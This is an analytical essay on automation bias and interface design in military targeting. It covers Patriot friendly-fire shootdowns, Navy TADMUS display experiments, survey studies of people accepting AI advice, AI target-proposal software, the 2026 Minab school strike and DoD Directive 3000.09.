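The Patriot's record looks excellent when measured against the opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, and estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If the number were one million, for illustration, two wrong shots would be an error rate of two per million.

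The two rates differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, with the same number of friendly observations and the same error rate, two of 902 shots would have been wrong, or about 0.2%. If Iraq had fired no missiles, every shot would have been wrong. The same software and crew can therefore be trustworthy during a mass attack but untrustworthy when almost everything in the air is friendly.

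The type of alarm mattered as well. Ten of the 11 shots were at supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those was a mistake. The only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case is too few to give a reliable error rate, but it fits the British complaint that the criteria did not reflect the known threat from Iraq.

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. He includes a case from two days after the Tornado's loss, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Including the case makes sense because Ding is studying how Patriot contributed to accidents, but two in 11 is the better figure for judging Patriot's own shots, since the battery did not fire at the F-16.

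### Hawley's warning and his findings

In 2004 the Army's chief of air defence, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train, and little of what they found surprised Hawley.

The trouble began with Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a threat, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Its automatic mode was also mostly all-or-none, with few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points," where an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

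When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War because crews could not engage ballistic missiles quickly enough by hand. The Army emerged from the war confident, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the mode, but he could not persuade officials. The laboratory published a version after the shootdowns as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). Hawley had foreseen the kind of error, though he says his field is poor at predicting when such errors will happen or how many there will be.

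Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, explains why the risk persisted. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers.) Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and training and operating procedures did not cover it. Crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

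Their training reinforced that belief. An Army inquiry criticised "rote drills" that rewarded crews for completing a procedure rather than for questioning an odd track. The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and moved them on before they became experts.

Better drills would not have solved the whole problem for Patriot's operators, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods, a difficulty known as the automation conundrum. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for automation that is too unreliable to leave alone but reliable enough to make its supervisors less attentive. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

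Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot control interface was so error-prone that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway. The Army had nonetheless examined Patriot's controls, displays and symbols for two decades, often by asking users for their opinions. Hawley criticizes these assessments, including his own profession's part in them, for treating Patriot as a hand-operated weapon long after its operators had become supervisors. Testing whether a soldier could read a symbol would not show whether he could tell when to disbelieve it.

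In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that the problems had more to do with the whole chain of command and control than with individual pieces of equipment. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy did not suit the conditions, and also that a battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems did not share data well.

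Hawley sets three requirements for the prudent use of such automation:

- Users must accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it.
- Crews need real expertise, built up over time on difficult cases.
- Developers must test designs with users early enough to change them.

The third requirement is close to Ding's theory of waterfall development. But Ding relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

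Hawley would keep the automatic mode for mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. He also considers too little trust a danger. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

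### What the Army changed

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and put situations like those of 2003 into training. Instructors also began teaching crews how to query the system about its classification of a track.

The Army replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This directly addresses the confusion Hawley describes by separating launcher readiness from permission to fire. According to Hawley, crews still needed more training because the new control changed how they used the system.

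Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and that soldiers still left hands-on jobs too soon to become proficient. Units could buy additional training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching methods his team had recommended for using it. In a 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems of 2003, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still too frequent. Similar errors kept appearing in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley's test evidence makes it hard to accept Scharre's 2016 claim that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns.

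### Were these normal accidents?

Scharre considers both shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. For the Tornado, he lists three independent safeguards that failed together: automated classification, IFF and the human operator.

They were not independent. The British inquiry found that silence on IFF was one of the reasons the software classified the jet as a missile, and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented this. The crew, in turn, had learned to trust the classification. Suppose that each safeguard fails once in 100 cases. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in a million cases. But if a silent transponder leads the software to misclassify one aircraft in 10, and the crew accepts nine misclassifications in 10, all three fail about once in 1,100 cases. (These numbers are invented, but they show how much the assumption of independence matters.)

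That chain is a good example of tight coupling, but the theory's other condition, that the interaction be unexpected, fits the Tornado shootdown poorly. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had secured a robust fix. Scharre quotes this finding and accepts that the IFF failure was preventable, though he thought the misclassification perhaps was not. In a later statement quoted by Ding, Scharre said that testers had also identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

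The board's public summary does not explain what was wrong with Mode 4. A general repair of Mode 4 might not have saved the Tornado, because a power fault in that one aircraft probably kept it from responding. Tighter criteria, a cockpit warning or a crew trained to wait might have prevented the shootdown.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a better fit, as Ding concedes. It involved an unlikely combination of ghost tracks, an improvised precaution, a forgotten mode and a nearby jet. Even so, someone who knew the two modes could have predicted, before any ghost track appeared, what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

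In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can either identify threats for a person to engage or fire on their own under supervision. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while Navy doctrine, staffing and training favoured human decisions. A Navy manual from 1991 warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty, but it also told them to assume that an aircraft was hostile if it did not reply correctly and time was short.

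The Patriot crews accepted a machine's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew acted on their own wrong belief despite correct data. If complexity alone explained the accidents, such similar systems should have failed in similar ways. Doctrine seems to have influenced the kind of error, but a handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer, and CSET regards neither as fail-safe. Aegis crews can switch on several identification functions separately, which is closer to the intermediate control that Hawley found lacking in Patriot, but this did not prevent the Vincennes shootdown.

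## Experiments on operators and recent targeting errors

Researchers can test how a display affects targeting errors by giving the same crew similar scenarios on two displays and comparing the mistakes. This approximates rerunning a shootdown with a different screen, which accident investigators cannot do. Few researchers have run such experiments for weapons, and the main published studies seldom count attacks on the wrong target, the most serious error.

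### The Navy's redesigned display

Two opposite mistakes led the US Navy to start TADMUS, its research programme on tactical decision making under stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) recounts that in 1987 the commander of the USS Stark did not engage an approaching aircraft because he believed it was no threat. The aircraft's missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew. The captain of the Vincennes fired on an aircraft that he wrongly believed was a threat. A useful display therefore had to help crews decide when not to fire as well as when to fire.

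Judging whether an aircraft is a threat is hard even with good data. An officer with full information would weigh about twelve variables, and two or three are rarely enough to decide. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but altitudes in between are ambiguous. The Iranian airliner was in this middle range when the Vincennes fired.

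The researchers first tested experienced officers on the existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some also kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. The officers were not in combat, so fear of combat cannot fully explain such errors.

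The new display left the decision to the officers and showed them data that the ship already held in a more useful form. The version that the paper describes included:

- an arrow showing whether a track was climbing, level or descending;
- a plot of the track's altitude and range over time, with the reach of each side's weapons;
- a chart of the planned responses and when to carry them out;
- a list of the evidence for and against the current assessment, with the assumptions behind it.

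Eight expert Navy teams tried an earlier prototype in a simulator. The peacekeeping scenarios contained many ambiguous tracks and gave the teams little time. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers balanced the order. This design keeps differences in skill between teams from distorting the comparison.

With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, but not at the late one, when the dangerous tracks may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They spent less time asking each other for basic data, and questions about speed, altitude and identity made up a smaller share of their requests for clarification.

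Those benefits are real, but the published results do not include a rate of mistaken engagements. Faster defence against real threats would have helped the Stark, but the Vincennes crew needed a display that made them doubt a false threat. The officers thought the list of evidence would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but this was only their opinion. The researchers also could not test each part of the display separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the altitude arrow.

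The programme's last experiment was less suited to isolating the display's effect. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) set out a plan to compare eight six-person teams on ordinary simulator displays with eight that had both the new display and extra training. If the second group did better, researchers could not tell from the main comparison whether the display or the training had helped. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly so that the researchers could refine the procedure.

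### Advice that may be wrong

The TADMUS designers wanted to support the officer's own reasoning. Other aids recommend an answer, which can lead to automation bias. In the early 2000s Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied software to help controllers redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Her test of a rough prototype showed a potential for automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. The test concerned how to divide the work between person and software, a larger change than rearranging a screen.

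In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked roughly 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

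In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI mattered more. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

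Switching is a rough measure of automation bias because some of the advice was right, and switching in those cases corrected a mistake. The participants were not soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

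Those percentages understate the danger because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. By both measures, cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably inflated. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those in which a cadet's first answer was right and the AI agreed, where keeping that answer does not show distrust. Kahn and colleagues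 acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot prove it because the researchers could not assign people to West Point at random and the two surveys took place three years apart. Cadets also scored 77% during practice, against 52% for the public, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference in results. The cadets were future officers taking a short survey for a little course credit, and few could have had the long experience with a reliable machine that Hawley thought made Patriot crews less vigilant.

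Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the label described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it did not. In the comparable group from the public, the rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). This result is relevant to interface design because it suggests that a sentence about reliability can influence trained users, though the study did not vary the screen layout or show that the label reduced errors.

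### Did a new display change the error rate?

None of these studies shows that a new display, independently of training and workload, reduced attacks on the wrong target. TADMUS comes closest, since its display helped the same teams notice critical contacts earlier and act in time. Noticing a contact too late or failing to act in time is also an error, so these results partly support the view that attributes accidents to design.

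Smaller laboratory tasks suggest that the way information is presented can by itself affect judgment. In one simulated radar task, people who saw all the cues at once tended to average them badly, while people who saw them in sequence gave too much weight to the first. The display changed the kind and degree of error but did not eliminate it. CSET compared Airbus and Boeing aircraft and found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, but this was a case study, not an experiment.

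### Approving targets that software proposes

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts surveyed deployed air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). Their main finding is that, over decades, automation has reduced operators to supervisors who often lack the time, understanding and situational awareness to make a deliberate decision about a particular target. An operator may still press the button, but the decision has largely been made by then. Their evidence includes the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, so it does not independently confirm the lessons of those cases.

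Targeting staffs now face a similar problem with software that searches large amounts of data and proposes what to attack. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

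An approver might see a marked building on a satellite image, a label such as "command post," a set of coordinates and buttons to approve or reject. That can look like a finished piece of analysis. Several facts behind it may be missing from the screen:

| Missing information | Mistake it can conceal |
|---|---|
| Age of the data | A building has changed use since the satellite photographed it |
| Source | Three reports that seem to agree all come from one old database |
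| Confidence | The software barely preferred "command post" to "school" |
| Alternatives | Another explanation fits the evidence nearly as well |

Approval also covers only what the software has put forward, and UNIDIR warned about such preselection in 2016.

Showing users the age of their data helps only if they can act on that information. In a simulation of infantry combat, a 10-second delay in the reported positions of friendly soldiers sharply reduced the value of a tracking aid, whether or not participants knew about the delay. A date on an old photograph could warn the approver that the building may have changed, but he would need a newer photograph to check.

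Volume makes such checks less likely. Suppose that software proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift and one officer must rule on all of them. He has one minute for each. If it takes five minutes to open the files and find the date and source of the evidence, he can check at most 120, or 20%, and must approve or reject the other 480 on sight. Suppose also that 2% of the proposals, or 12, are wrong. Even if his checks find every error they cover, a random selection would catch two or three of the 12. If a better screen cut the check to one minute, he could check all 600, as long as nobody responded by doubling the number of proposals. (The figures are invented, but the trade-off is real.)

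Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 300 sound target proposals has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, such as a school proposed as a target.

The interface does not determine how strictly strikes are approved. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected combatants in Gaza as targets, said operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a clearer screen would have shown operators more about each proposal without changing the threshold for a strike.

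### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Reports put the death toll at 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that an investigation had opened in March and investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results had not been released.

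The fullest explanation comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. According to the summary in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, they named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline mentions only AI, although his summary lists all four causes. Until the Pentagon releases the review, AI's part in the strike remains an allegation, but it comes from people who were apparently close to the inquiry.

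Critics had linked the strike to automation well before then. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's opinion is informed, but it concerns a type of weapon and does not establish how this school became a target.

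"Overreliance on AI" could describe several failures. The software may have proposed the school from old data, or analysts may have chosen it and used software only to speed up the paperwork. The approvers may have seen the date of the imagery and ignored it, or the screen may never have shown it. Of these, only the missing date would clearly be an interface failure. Old imagery could also have misled a staff working entirely by hand, though a larger staff with more time would have had a better chance of noticing its age.

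Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, as The Yeshiva World reports, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second program could catch an outdated record if it uses newer evidence, but if it uses the same old imagery, a matching result would raise confidence without providing any new information.

Even less is known about a more recent American loss. An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft," according to a preliminary Central Command assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). No investigation has found an interface cause.

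### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023, requires a weapon's interface to have displays that trained operators can readily understand, transparent feedback, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The last requirement is directly relevant to Patriot's launchers. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for training that explains the limits of a system's autonomy.

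These rules apply to weapon systems. Software that proposes targets to headquarters staff is not itself a weapon, so a program such as Maven probably falls outside the rules even when its output leads to a missile strike.

The directive does not specify how many operators must understand a display, how quickly, or under how much pressure. Testers could use the TADMUS method, in which experienced crews work through comparable scenarios with the old and new displays in a balanced order. They would need to add friendly and neutral tracks whose identity they know, count both wrong shots and missed threats, and change one feature at a time. They could also have the machine give deliberately wrong advice, as in the survey experiments, to see whether operators check it or merely agree with it.

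Such tests need many decisions because errors are rare. To show reliably that a new display had cut wrong engagements from 2% of decisions to 1%, testers would need roughly 2,300 decisions with each display, even if every decision were independent. The TADMUS display experiment had 32 runs in all. Harder scenarios, in which crews make more errors, reduce the number of decisions needed. If crews erred in 20% of decisions with the old display and 10% with the new one, about 200 decisions with each would be enough. Such a test could show which display is better under pressure, but not how often a crew would shoot at the wrong aircraft on an ordinary day, when nearly everything on the screen is friendly.
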